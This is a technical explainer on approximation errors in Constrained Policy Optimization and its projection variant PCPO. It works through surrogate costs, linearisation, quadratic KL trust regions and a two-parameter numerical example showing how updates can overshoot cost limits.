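# Approximation errors in constrained policy optimisation: linearised costs, quadratic KL, conjugate gradient and line search

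## The constrained update and the approximations made to compute it

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a program, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward, while aiming to keep an expected cost below a fixed limit. The cost usually measures something the designer wants to restrict, such as time spent in an unsafe place. Both algorithms improve the program through many small updates. Each update is in principle the solution to an optimisation problem, but in practice both algorithms solve a simpler problem that approximates it near the program's current behaviour. The approximation error can leave an update over the cost limit.

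Constrained Policy Optimization and its projection variant both build on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which has no cost limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) added the limit, and *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, ICLR 2020) presented the projection variant.

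### Policies, rewards and costs

In one task that Achiam and colleagues used to test CPO, for example, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", earns reward for running around a wide circle. The safe region is a strip narrower than the circle, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends outside the strip.

A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. For the ant, a neural network computes these probabilities, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, of which there are thousands. Running the policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, with a reward $r_t$ at each time step $t$. The policy's expected discounted reward is the average, over many such runs, of a weighted sum:

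$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Achiam and colleagues set it to 0.995, at which a reward 138 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. The expected discounted cost $J_C(\pi)$ is the same sum with the cost at each step in place of the reward. A robot that stayed outside the strip forever would run up a discounted cost of $1/(1-0.995)=200$. The cost limit $d$ for the ant was 10, which allows it roughly a twentieth of its discounted time outside. (Achiam and colleagues in fact applied the limit to a slightly inflated cost, as a safety margin.)

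A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a starting distribution and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The goal is to find the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$ among those with $J_C(\pi)\le d$. When the process is small and its transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds that policy exactly. The ant's state is 32 continuous numbers, which rules out this method, so CPO and PCPO start from some policy and improve it locally.

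To improve a policy locally, one has to compare a new policy with the current one. The advantage function does this for a single action. For cost it is

$$A_C^{\pi}(s,a)=Q_C^{\pi}(s,a)-V_C^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V_C^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted cost of following $\pi$ from state $s$, and $Q_C^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. A positive value means that the action costs more than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The reward advantage $A^\pi$ has the same form. The discounted state distribution,

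$$d^{\pi}(s)=(1-\gamma)\big[p_0(s)+\gamma p_1(s)+\gamma^2 p_2(s)+\cdots\big],$$

where $p_t(s)$ is the chance that a run of the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$, gives the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state. (The superscript tells it apart from the cost limit $d$.)

Finally, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

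$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. To compare two policies, CPO averages the divergence over the states that the current policy visits, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ denotes this average. Suppose a policy picks between two actions with equal probability in every state. Achiam and colleagues capped the average at 0.01 in their experiments, which allows the probabilities to move to about 57/43 in every state. Yang and colleagues used a cap of 0.0001, which allows only about 50.7/49.3.

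### The ideal update

Call the current policy $\pi_k$. The ideal next policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance between policies and the step size $\delta$ caps it. The cap matters because the performance of a neural network policy can collapse after a single bad update.

The difficulty lies in checking $J_C(\pi)\le d$, because the algorithm only has data from running $\pi_k$, while an optimiser has to consider many candidate policies. Running each candidate to measure its cost would be slow. On a physical machine, such as the industrial robot arm that Achiam and colleagues give as a motivating case, it could also cause the harm that the constraint is meant to prevent. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's cost from another policy's data. This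 is itself a hard problem, and Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to avoid it.

### The surrogate problem

Their way round it starts from an exact identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

$$J_C(\pi)=J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

The new policy's cost equals the old policy's cost plus a correction that averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that policy visits. We can estimate most of this from data collected under the old policy, reweighting each recorded action by $\pi(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$ to account for the new policy's action probabilities. But the old data don't show which states the new policy would visit, so the surrogate cost uses the old policy's state distribution, $d^{\pi_k}$, in place of $d^{\pi}$.

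At $\pi=\pi_k$ the surrogate has the correct value and gradient, so its error begins at second order. Schulman and colleagues explain the error by imagining the old and new policies run side by side with the same random numbers. The surrogate includes the effect of the first time they choose different actions but omits the effect of later disagreements. If the chance of disagreeing in any state is at most $\alpha$, the error is of order $\alpha^2$. In the ant's case, the surrogate includes the cost of one extra lean towards the edge of the strip, but omits the higher cost of the next lean, which starts closer to the edge.

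Putting surrogates in place of both reward and cost, and using the average KL divergence as the distance, gives the problem that CPO sets out to solve:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ &\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\ \ &J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\\ &\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.\end{aligned}$$

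The last line defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogates to be believable. CPO took this constraint from TRPO, where Schulman and colleagues had used it in place of an update that they proved never lowers the reward. That update maximises the surrogate reward minus a penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state. The penalty coefficient is $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. At the discount factor of 0.99 in their robot experiments, the coefficient is about 39,600 times $\epsilon$, and the resulting steps would be tiny. They therefore replaced the penalty with a hard cap on the divergence, and then capped the average instead of the maximum because a separate cap in every state is impractical. They could test this second change only on a small pole-balancing task, where capping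 the maximum gave somewhat slower learning and otherwise similar results.

Achiam and colleagues took the same approach to cost. They formulated an update that would always keep the true cost under the limit by adding to the surrogate cost a term that grows with the square root of the KL divergence. With $\gamma$ close to 1, that term grows steeply and the steps might again be small, so CPO drops it and relies on the trust region. They also derived a new bound in terms of the average divergence, which provides a worst-case guarantee for the surrogate problem above.

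PCPO uses the same approximations in two stages. It first takes a TRPO step that ignores cost, then moves to the nearest policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit. The formula for the second stage in the main text of Yang and colleagues' paper omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which their appendix includes. At $\gamma=0.995$, using the formula without this factor would understate the predicted change in cost 200-fold.

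### From the ideal update to a computable step

Even the surrogate problem takes too much computation to solve directly when the policy is a neural network. The step a program takes differs from the ideal update by six approximations, including the surrogate itself. Below, $\Delta=\theta-\theta_k$ is the change in the parameters.

1. True cost to surrogate cost. This loses the effect of the new policy visiting different states.

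2. Exact expectation to sample average. This brings in noise, and sometimes bias. Achiam and colleagues ran the current policy for 50,000 or 100,000 time steps per update and averaged over what they saw. They had to estimate the advantages as well, with the help of further neural networks. In the harder tasks one setting of that estimator greatly exaggerated the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. When Yang and colleagues cut their samples to 1% of the usual number, both reward and cost fluctuated more.

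3. Surrogate cost to linearised cost. The program keeps only $c+b^{\top}\Delta$, where the constraint value $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the current policy's distance from the limit (negative when there is slack) and $b$ is the gradient of the surrogate cost. This loses the curvature. For a step of length $\varepsilon$, *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a later method of the same family, puts the predicted change at order $\varepsilon$ and the error at order $\varepsilon^2$, provided that the gradient varies smoothly. Halving a short step thus halves the predicted change and cuts the error to about a quarter. The reward gets the same treatment, with gradient $g$.

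4. KL divergence to quadratic KL, $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$. The Fisher matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average KL divergence at the current policy. There is no constant or linear term to keep, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there. This loses the third-order and higher terms, and with them the difference between measuring from old policy to new, as TRPO does, and from new to old, as CPO does. Both directions have the same $H$.

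5. Exact solution of the linear systems to truncated conjugate gradient. The step depends on $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. For the 8,206-parameter walking robot in the TRPO experiments, $H$ would have some 67 million entries. Conjugate gradient is an iterative solver that never needs the whole matrix, only its product with one vector at a time. Stopping it early loses accuracy in the direction of the step. Schulman and colleagues stopped after 10 iterations because more did not speed up learning, and Yang and colleagues also used 10. The original finding concerned reward alone, since TRPO has no cost limit to respect.

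6. Full step to backtracked step, in CPO only. The program shortens the proposed step until it passes checks on the sampled surrogates and the KL divergence. This gives up some progress, and occasionally all of it: in the constrained algorithm of *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the policy stays where it is if no shortened step passes within a fixed number of tries. PCPO has no such search, and Yang and colleagues count that among its advantages.

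Recent work still uses much the same methods. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses surrogates because evaluating arbitrary policies directly is infeasible. It then linearises reward and cost, approximates the KL divergence with a quadratic, and uses conjugate gradient. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits a measure of value at risk instead of the expected cost, but it uses the same two Taylor expansions and a line search modelled on CPO's.

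### What the proofs cover

The CPO and PCPO papers both prove bounds on how much reward one update can lose and how far it can push the cost above its limit. Achiam and colleagues prove theirs for a policy that solves the surrogate problem with true expectations and the true KL divergence, which is the problem after the first replacement in the list. The code takes the step that results after the sixth. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge this and give the "various approximations" as their reason for building a safety margin into the cost.

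The proof of CPO's cost bound requires only that the new policy satisfy the surrogate cost constraint and lie inside the trust region. The policy need not be the best available, so a shortened step that meets both conditions still inherits the bound. However, CPO's line search checks the conditions on a finite sample, so it can accept a step that violates them, and some implementations loosen them further. In OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the documentation page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, the code accepts a KL divergence of up to 1.5 times the target.

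Yang and colleagues prove their bounds for the two-stage surrogate problem, and they need more assumptions. The set of policies within the cost limit must be closed and convex (a straight line between any two of its members stays inside it), and the KL divergence must be nearly the same in both directions. For a policy that starts over the limit, the proof also replaces one KL term with its quadratic approximation and drops another term as negligible. The set would be convex if the policy could assign any probabilities to actions, because the surrogate cost is linear in those probabilities. But a neural network of fixed size can represent only some policies, and the set of parameters that keep it within the limit may have any shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the real constraint set may not be convex, but argue that a linear approximation is accurate enough when $\delta$ is small.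 Their $\delta$ was a hundredth of the value in the CPO experiments, which makes the argument plausible for their results. However, it does not establish how small $\delta$ must be, and PCPO takes its step without checking.

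## How CPO and PCPO compute a step

Once the program has replaced the cost and reward with straight-line estimates and the KL divergence with a quadratic, each update comes down to a geometry problem. It looks for the parameter change $\Delta$ that solves

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\Delta}\ &g^{\top}\Delta\\ \text{subject to}\ \ &c+b^{\top}\Delta\le 0,\\ &\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta.\end{aligned}$$

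The cost limit is now a plane, and the trust region is an ellipsoid centred on the current policy. CPO finds the best point inside the ellipsoid that is also on the side of the plane that satisfies the cost limit. PCPO first takes the best step inside the ellipsoid without applying the cost limit, then moves back to the plane if that step has crossed it.

Both methods need $H$ to be positive definite, meaning that $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$ is positive for every non-zero $\Delta$. For a Fisher matrix, this quantity is only guaranteed not to be negative. If two parameters of a network have the same effect, for instance, raising one and lowering the other may leave the policy unchanged, and the ellipsoid is then unbounded in that direction. Achiam et al. and Yang et al. both assume that $H$ is positive definite.

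### A two-parameter example

Take a policy with only two parameters, and let

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad g=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \delta=0.01,\quad c=-0.05.$$

Raising the first parameter increases reward and cost by 2 each per unit. Raising the second increases reward by 1 per unit and, to first order, has no effect on cost. For the ant, the first might be how wide a circle it runs and the second how fast it moves its legs. The 4 in $H$ means that a change in the first parameter adds four times as much to the quadratic KL, which the trust region limits, as an equal change in the second.

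The current policy is 0.05 under its cost limit. The linearised cost rises by $2\Delta_1$, so the constraint is $\Delta_1\le 0.025$. The trust region is an ellipse that extends 0.071 from its centre along the first axis and 0.141 along the second.

### CPO's solution

Achiam and colleagues solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, which act as prices on the two constraints. Let $\lambda$ be the price of KL divergence and $\nu$ the price of cost, neither of them negative. For any $\Delta$ that satisfies both constraints,

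$$g^{\top}\Delta\ \le\ g^{\top}\Delta-\lambda\big(\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta-\delta\big)-\nu\big(c+b^{\top}\Delta\big),$$

because both brackets are zero or negative. When $\lambda$ is above zero, the right-hand side is a quadratic in $\Delta$ with a single peak, at

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

Putting this back in gives an upper limit on the reward gain that no longer depends on $\Delta$:

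$$g^{\top}\Delta\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\lambda}\big(q-2\nu r+\nu^2 s\big)+\lambda\delta-\nu c,$$

$$q=g^{\top}H^{-1}g,\qquad r=g^{\top}H^{-1}b,\qquad s=b^{\top}H^{-1}b.$$

Here $q$ and $s$ are the squared lengths of the reward and cost gradients, measured with $H^{-1}$, and $r$ is positive when raising the reward tends to raise the cost.

The dual problem is to find the Lagrange multipliers that minimise this upper limit. It has only two unknowns, however many parameters the network has. If some $\Delta$ strictly satisfies both constraints, the smallest upper limit equals the largest achievable reward gain, and substituting the minimising multipliers into the formula for $\Delta$ gives the best step.

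For a fixed $\lambda$, the best cost price is

$$\nu=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r+\lambda c}{s}\Big).$$

If $\nu=0$, the cost limit has no influence on the step. Minimising over $\lambda$ then gives $\lambda=\sqrt{q/2\delta}$, and the result is the TRPO step,

$$\Delta_{\text{TRPO}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}}\,H^{-1}g.$$

If $\nu$ is positive, the best step lies exactly on the plane. Substituting $\nu=(r+\lambda c)/s$ and minimising over $\lambda$ gives

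$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}}.$$

An easy way to choose between the two cases is to compute the TRPO step and check whether it satisfies $c+b^{\top}\Delta\le0$. If it does, that step is the answer, since adding the cost constraint can't improve on the best step without it. Achiam and colleagues get the same result by computing a candidate $\lambda$ for each case, restricting it to the range where that case applies, and keeping the one with the better dual value.

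In the example $q=2$, $r=1$ and $s=1$. The TRPO step is $0.1\times(0.5,\,1)=(0.05,\,0.1)$, with a predicted cost change of 0.1. There is only 0.05 of slack, so this step would end 0.05 over the limit and the cost constraint has to bind. The multipliers are

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{2-1}{0.02-0.0025}}\approx7.56,\qquad \nu\approx1-7.56\times0.05\approx0.622,$$

and the CPO step is

$$\Delta_{\text{CPO}}\approx\frac{1}{7.56}\begin{pmatrix}(2-1.244)/4\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.025\\0.132\end{pmatrix}.$$

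This step's predicted cost change is $2\times0.025=0.05$, which equals the slack. Its quadratic KL is $\tfrac12(4\times0.025^2+0.1323^2)=0.01$, which equals the trust-region limit. The predicted reward gain is $0.05+0.132=0.182$. The dual at these two multipliers gives an upper bound of 0.182 as well, so no other allowed step has a larger predicted gain.

The multiplier $\nu$ is the predicted increase in reward per unit increase in the cost limit, for small increases. With $\nu = 0.622$, raising the limit by 0.01 should add about 0.006 to the gain. CPO recomputes $\nu$ at every update. The primal-dual methods with which Achiam and colleagues compare it carry $\nu$ over from one update to the next and adjust it gradually, so it can lag when the policy changes quickly.

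### Whether the plane meets the trust region

The formula for $\lambda$ breaks down if $c^2/s$ exceeds $2\delta$, because the quantity under the square root is then negative. Geometrically, the plane has missed the ellipsoid. The point on the plane that is closest to the current policy, as measured by quadratic KL, is

$$\Delta=-\frac{c}{s}H^{-1}b,\qquad\text{with}\quad \tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta=\frac{c^2}{2s}.$$

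If this exceeds $\delta$, no point of the plane lies in the trust region. If $c$ is negative, the whole trust region is then under the linearised limit, and CPO can take the TRPO step. If $c$ is positive, the whole region is over the limit, so the update is infeasible and CPO instead takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

By the same test, no step inside the trust region can change the linearised cost by more than $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, which is 0.141 in the example. If a policy has more than 0.141 of slack, the approximated problem can be solved without the cost constraint for that update.

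The CPO paper drops a factor of one half, which matters to anyone implementing the algorithm from it. Achiam and colleagues write the trust region as $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta$ in the main text but as $\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta$ in the appendix theorem that solves the problem, so the theorem's $\delta$ is $2\delta$ here. The theorem also minimises where the main text maximises, which flips the signs of $g$ and $r$. The mismatch in the factor starts in the main text, where the dual has a term $\lambda\delta/2$ that should be $\lambda\delta$.

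Using the theorem with $\delta=0.01$ in the example would give a step of $(0.025,\,0.087)$ and a quadratic KL of 0.005, half the intended amount, which is merely cautious. Mixing the two conventions is riskier, because a program that compared $c^2/s$ with $\delta$ and then took a full-sized step could leave out a cost limit that the step could cross. OmniSafe's CPO source code (2023) uses $2\delta$ throughout.

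The test also requires $b$ and $c$ to be in the same units, and the OmniSafe code appears to get this wrong. It sets $c$ to the average cost per episode minus the limit, but computes $b$ from an average over single time steps. The update function doesn't convert between the two, so $b$ is much too small relative to $c$ unless the cost advantages have already been rescaled.

Suppose $b$ in the example were too small by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 at $\gamma=0.995$. Then $s$ would be 40,000 times too small, and $c^2/s$ would be 100 instead of 0.0025. The test would place the plane far outside the trust region, so the program would take the TRPO step and exceed the correctly scaled linearised limit by 0.05. The line search in the same code wouldn't catch the mistake, because it compares the same mismatched quantities. An algorithm with this fault would mostly alternate between ignoring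 cost while under the limit and ignoring reward while over it.

### PCPO's two stages

The first stage of PCPO is the TRPO step given above. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes its direction, $H^{-1}g$, as the natural gradient, scaled to fit the trust region. This direction raises reward fastest for a given quadratic KL, whereas $g$ raises it fastest for a given distance in parameter space. TRPO follows this step with a line search, but PCPO follows it directly with the projection.

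The second stage looks for the nearest point that satisfies the linearised cost constraint:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \tfrac12(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{TRPO}})^{\top}L\,(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{TRPO}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}\Delta\le0.$$

The matrix $L$ determines how distance is measured when finding the nearest point. With $L=H$, distance is measured by quadratic KL. With $L=I$, the identity matrix, it is the ordinary distance between parameter values (the $L^2$ norm).

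If the TRPO step already satisfies the constraint, nothing happens. Otherwise the solution has to move along $-L^{-1}b$ until it reaches the plane. Each unit of movement in that direction lowers the linearised cost by $b^{\top}L^{-1}b$, and the amount to remove is $b^{\top}\Delta_{\text{TRPO}}+c$. Dividing one by the other gives the whole update in one line:

$$\Delta_{\text{PCPO}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}}\,H^{-1}g-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sqrt{2\delta/q}\;r+c}{b^{\top}L^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b.$$

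Yang and colleagues write $a$ for the cost gradient and $b$ for the constraint value, so their formula looks different only because of its notation.

In the example, the TRPO step has 0.05 too much cost. With the KL metric, $b^{\top}H^{-1}b=1$ and $H^{-1}b=(0.5,\,0)$, so

$$\Delta_{\text{PCPO}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.05\\0.1\end{pmatrix}-0.05\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.025\\0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

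The quadratic KL is $\tfrac12(4\times0.025^2+0.1^2)=0.00625$, and the predicted reward gain is $0.05+0.1=0.15$. The $L^2$ projection gives the same point here because $b$ lies along an axis of the ellipse, so both metrics project in the same direction.

When there are several cost limits, Yang and colleagues propose projecting onto each constraint in turn. CPO adds one multiplier per limit and solves the larger dual problem numerically.

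### Why the choice of metric matters

The two metrics usually give different steps. In this example, $H$, $g$ and $\delta$ are unchanged, but both parameters affect cost, with $b=(1,\,1)$, and the policy starts exactly on the limit, with $c=0$. The KL projection gives a step of $(0.02,\,-0.02)$ and a predicted reward gain of 0.02. The $L^2$ projection gives $(-0.025,\,0.025)$, in the opposite direction along the plane, and the predicted reward falls by 0.025. This happens because the TRPO stage stretches the step towards the second parameter, where a given change adds less KL, and the $L^2$ projection then removes cost without allowing for that stretch.

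Yang and colleagues give a condition under which the $L^2$ version should improve the reward: the step must be small enough and no singular value of $H$ may exceed 1. In this example, dividing $H$ by 4 meets the condition, but the predicted reward still falls by 0.05. In their proof, they treat a comparison between two sums as if it held for each pair of terms, which may not be true when the terms have different signs.

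The two versions also stop at different points on the cost limit. The KL version stops when $g$ and $b$ point the same way, so no small move along the limit can raise reward to first order. The $L^2$ version stops when $H^{-1}g$ and $b$ point the same way, and better policies may still exist nearby.

When the current policy is within the limit, the KL projection can't increase the quadratic KL of the step, so the result stays inside the approximated trust region. The $L^2$ projection can leave that region. With $g=(0,\,1)$ and $b=(1,\,1)$, again starting on the limit, it gives a quadratic KL of 0.0125, a quarter more than $\delta$.

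All of this favours the KL metric, but it assumes $H$ is known. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the $L^2$ version kept to the cost limit better, while the KL version improved reward more steadily. They suggest that when $H$ is badly estimated or ill-conditioned, multiplying the cost gradient $b$ by $H^{-1}$ can point the correction in the wrong direction. The $L^2$ projection avoids this error because it uses $b$ directly. To save computation, they also reused the Fisher matrix from the first stage in the KL projection, reasoning that the step was small.

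### The two steps compared

With the KL metric, CPO and PCPO are closer than their derivations suggest. When the cost constraint binds, rearranging either formula gives

$$\Delta=-\frac{c}{s}H^{-1}b+t\,H^{-1}\!\Big(g-\frac{r}{s}\,b\Big).$$

The opening term goes from the current policy to the nearest point on the plane. The other slides along the plane in the direction that gains the most reward for its KL, by an amount $t$. The algorithms differ only in $t$:

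$$t_{\text{CPO}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta-c^2/s}{q-r^2/s}},\qquad t_{\text{PCPO}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}}.$$

CPO moves along the constraint boundary until it reaches the edge of the trust region. PCPO moves along the boundary by the part of the TRPO step that remains after the projection. In the example, both movements start at $(0.025,\,0)$ and run parallel to the second axis, with CPO moving 0.132 and PCPO moving 0.1.

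| Step | $\Delta$ | Predicted reward gain | Linearised cost minus limit | Quadratic KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | (0.05, 0.1) | 0.2 | +0.05 | 0.01 |
| CPO | (0.025, 0.132) | 0.182 | 0 | 0.01 |
| PCPO, either metric | (0.025, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.00625 |

PCPO's predicted reward gain is about 18% smaller than CPO's. The gap grows as the reward and cost gradients become more closely aligned, because $q-r^2/s$ then shrinks towards zero and CPO moves further along the constraint boundary. In the variation with $b=(1,\,1)$ and $c=0$, CPO's step is $(0.063,\,-0.063)$, more than three times as long as PCPO's with the KL metric. A longer step gains more reward if the approximations hold, but it is also more vulnerable to errors in them.

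PCPO leaves some of the trust region unused in the example, but like CPO it has no margin on cost, because both end on the linearised limit. Both satisfy the approximated constraints exactly, so if either new policy has a cost above the limit or a KL divergence above 0.01, the approximations must be the cause.

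## Error from linearising the cost constraint

CPO and PCPO both aim for a plane on which the predicted cost equals the limit. The new policy's true cost differs from the prediction by the sum of two errors:

$$\text{true}-\text{linearised}=\underbrace{(\text{surrogate}-\text{linearised})}_{\text{curvature error}}+\underbrace{(\text{true}-\text{surrogate})}_{\text{state-shift error}}.$$

The curvature error arises because the surrogate cost is nonlinear in the policy parameters, and the linearised cost omits its curvature. The state-shift error arises because the new policy visits states with different frequencies from the old one. Either error can be positive or negative, and a negative error makes the step safer than predicted.

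### Curvature error

Let $K$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the surrogate cost. Taylor's theorem gives the curvature error exactly:

$$\text{surrogate}-\text{linearised}=\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}K\Delta,$$

with $K$ taken at some point between the old parameters and the new ones. If no eigenvalue of $K$ exceeds $L$ in absolute value near the current policy, the error is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, which is the form that *CSPO* uses.

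This formula uses the step's length in parameter space, but the trust region limits the step's KL divergence. To connect the two, let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio of $|\Delta^{\top}K\Delta|$ to $\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$ over all directions, which is the largest curvature per unit of KL. Since $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta$, the curvature error is at most $\kappa\delta$. The predicted change in cost can be as large as $\sqrt{2\delta s}$. Reducing $\delta$ by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the largest predicted change by a factor of 10 and the largest error by a factor of 100.

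Suppose that, in the two-parameter example, changing the parameters by $x$ and $y$ really changes the surrogate cost by $2x+3y^2$. The cost's gradient at the current policy is still $(2,0)$, so both algorithms compute the same steps as before. For the ant, this would mean that moving its legs slightly faster barely changes its time outside the strip, but moving them much faster carries it wide on the turns.

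The CPO step of $(0.025,\,0.132)$ now adds $0.05+3\times0.0175=0.1025$ to the cost. The policy had 0.05 of slack, so it ends 0.0525 over the limit. The PCPO step of $(0.025,\,0.1)$ adds 0.08 and ends 0.03 over. CPO does worse because it moves further along the plane, and the error grows with the square of that distance.

With $\delta=0.0001$ and the same slack, both algorithms would take the TRPO step, which adds only 0.0103 to the cost and stays well below the limit. For a fair comparison, the slack has to shrink with the step, to 0.005. Each step then has the same direction as before and a tenth of the length.

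| $\delta$ | Slack | Step | Predicted cost change | Surrogate cost change | Excess over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | CPO | 0.05 | 0.1025 | 0.0525 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | PCPO | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | CPO | 0.005 | 0.005525 | 0.000525 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | PCPO | 0.005 | 0.0053 | 0.0003 |

For CPO, the error falls from 105% of the predicted change to 10.5%.

### What makes the curvature large

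The surrogate cost is linear in the action probabilities, so its curvature comes entirely from how the parameters determine those probabilities. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) studies this for reward, and the same mathematics applies to cost. For a Gaussian policy whose mean is a weighted sum of state features, the paper's smoothness constants grow with the square of the features' size and with $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the policy's standard deviation. When $\sigma$ is small, a small shift in the mean changes most of the actions the policy picks.

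The trust region largely compensates for narrowness, because the KL divergence of such a shift also grows with $1/\sigma^2$. For a policy of this kind with fixed $\sigma$ and features $\phi$, the two matrices at the current policy are

$$K=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(z^2-1)\,A_C(s,a)\,\frac{\phi\phi^{\top}}{\sigma^2}\Big],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\phi\phi^{\top}}{\sigma^2}\Big],$$

where $z$ is the action's distance from the centre in units of $\sigma$. The factor $z^2-1$ averages about 0.97 in absolute value. If $A_{\max}$ is the largest cost advantage in absolute value, $\kappa$ is therefore at most about $A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and $\sigma$ has dropped out. At $\gamma=0.995$, ignoring third-order terms, the curvature error is at most about $2A_{\max}$ for $\delta=0.01$ and $0.02A_{\max}$ for $\delta=0.0001$.

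A neural network adds a further term, because the centre of the bell curve changes nonlinearly with the parameters. $H$ contains only the first derivatives of the centre, so the trust region can be wide in a direction where this nonlinearity is strong. Similarly, the running example has a curvature of 6 along the second parameter, where $H$ has its smaller entry, so the error can reach $6\delta=0.06$. If the same curvature were along the first parameter, where $H$ is 4, the error could reach only 0.015.

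CPO and PCPO use the cost gradient to work out how far to move, so a steep cost causes linearisation error only if its steepness changes over the step. *CSPO* links overshooting to steep constraint boundaries, but that link concerns methods that penalise every violation equally, however steep the cost is.

### A policy at its limit

A policy well below the cost limit can tolerate these errors, but when reward and cost conflict, the algorithm lets the cost rise towards the limit to gain more reward. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO brought the cost almost exactly to the limit in their two point-mass tasks and kept it there. At the limit, $c$ is close to zero and the linearised constraint is $b^{\top}\Delta\le0$. A step along the plane $b^{\top}\Delta=0$ has a predicted cost change of zero, so any actual change is error, and any increase violates the limit. Even random errors that average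 zero would put the policy over the limit about half the time. Cost shaping helps by moving the target below the real limit.

With $c=0$ in the running example, CPO's step is $(0,\,0.141)$ and the cost rises by 0.06, the worst case for that trust region. PCPO's step is $(0,\,0.1)$ and the cost rises by 0.03. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.0001 reduces the increases to 0.0006 and 0.0003.

When a policy is on its limit, both algorithms move along the same line, so the ratio of their second-order errors depends only on their step lengths. From the formulas for $t$, the ratio of CPO's error to PCPO's is $q/(q-r^2/s)$, which is 2 here and 10 in the earlier variation with $b=(1,1)$. Any advantage PCPO has in keeping to the limit may therefore come partly from its shorter steps.

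The errors don't accumulate across updates, because each update measures the cost again and targets the limit from there. If $g$ and $H$ stay the same, CPO's next step from the point 0.06 over the limit would end 0.016 over. But while the policy keeps moving and its cost keeps curving upwards, the cost will tend to stay slightly above the limit.

### State-shift error

Let $\bar A(s)$ be the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$. Because the surrogate uses the old policy's states instead of the new policy's, the state-shift error is

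$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(d^{\pi}(s)-d^{\pi_k}(s)\big)\,\bar A(s).$$

Both factors in the sum are zero when the policies are identical. The visits are then the same, and $\bar A(s)$ is zero because a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state. For a small step, each factor is roughly proportional to the step size, so their product is roughly proportional to its square. The surrogate and the true cost therefore agree to first order, and $b$ is the gradient of both.

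A single Taylor remainder can cover both the linearisation error and the error from the shift in states. The constraint function in *CSPO* averages over the new policy's states, so it equals the true cost by Kakade and Langford's identity. The function's $L$ therefore includes the curvature that the shift in states adds. However, the remainder doesn't show how large that curvature is, and the practical version of the algorithm uses data from the old policy instead.

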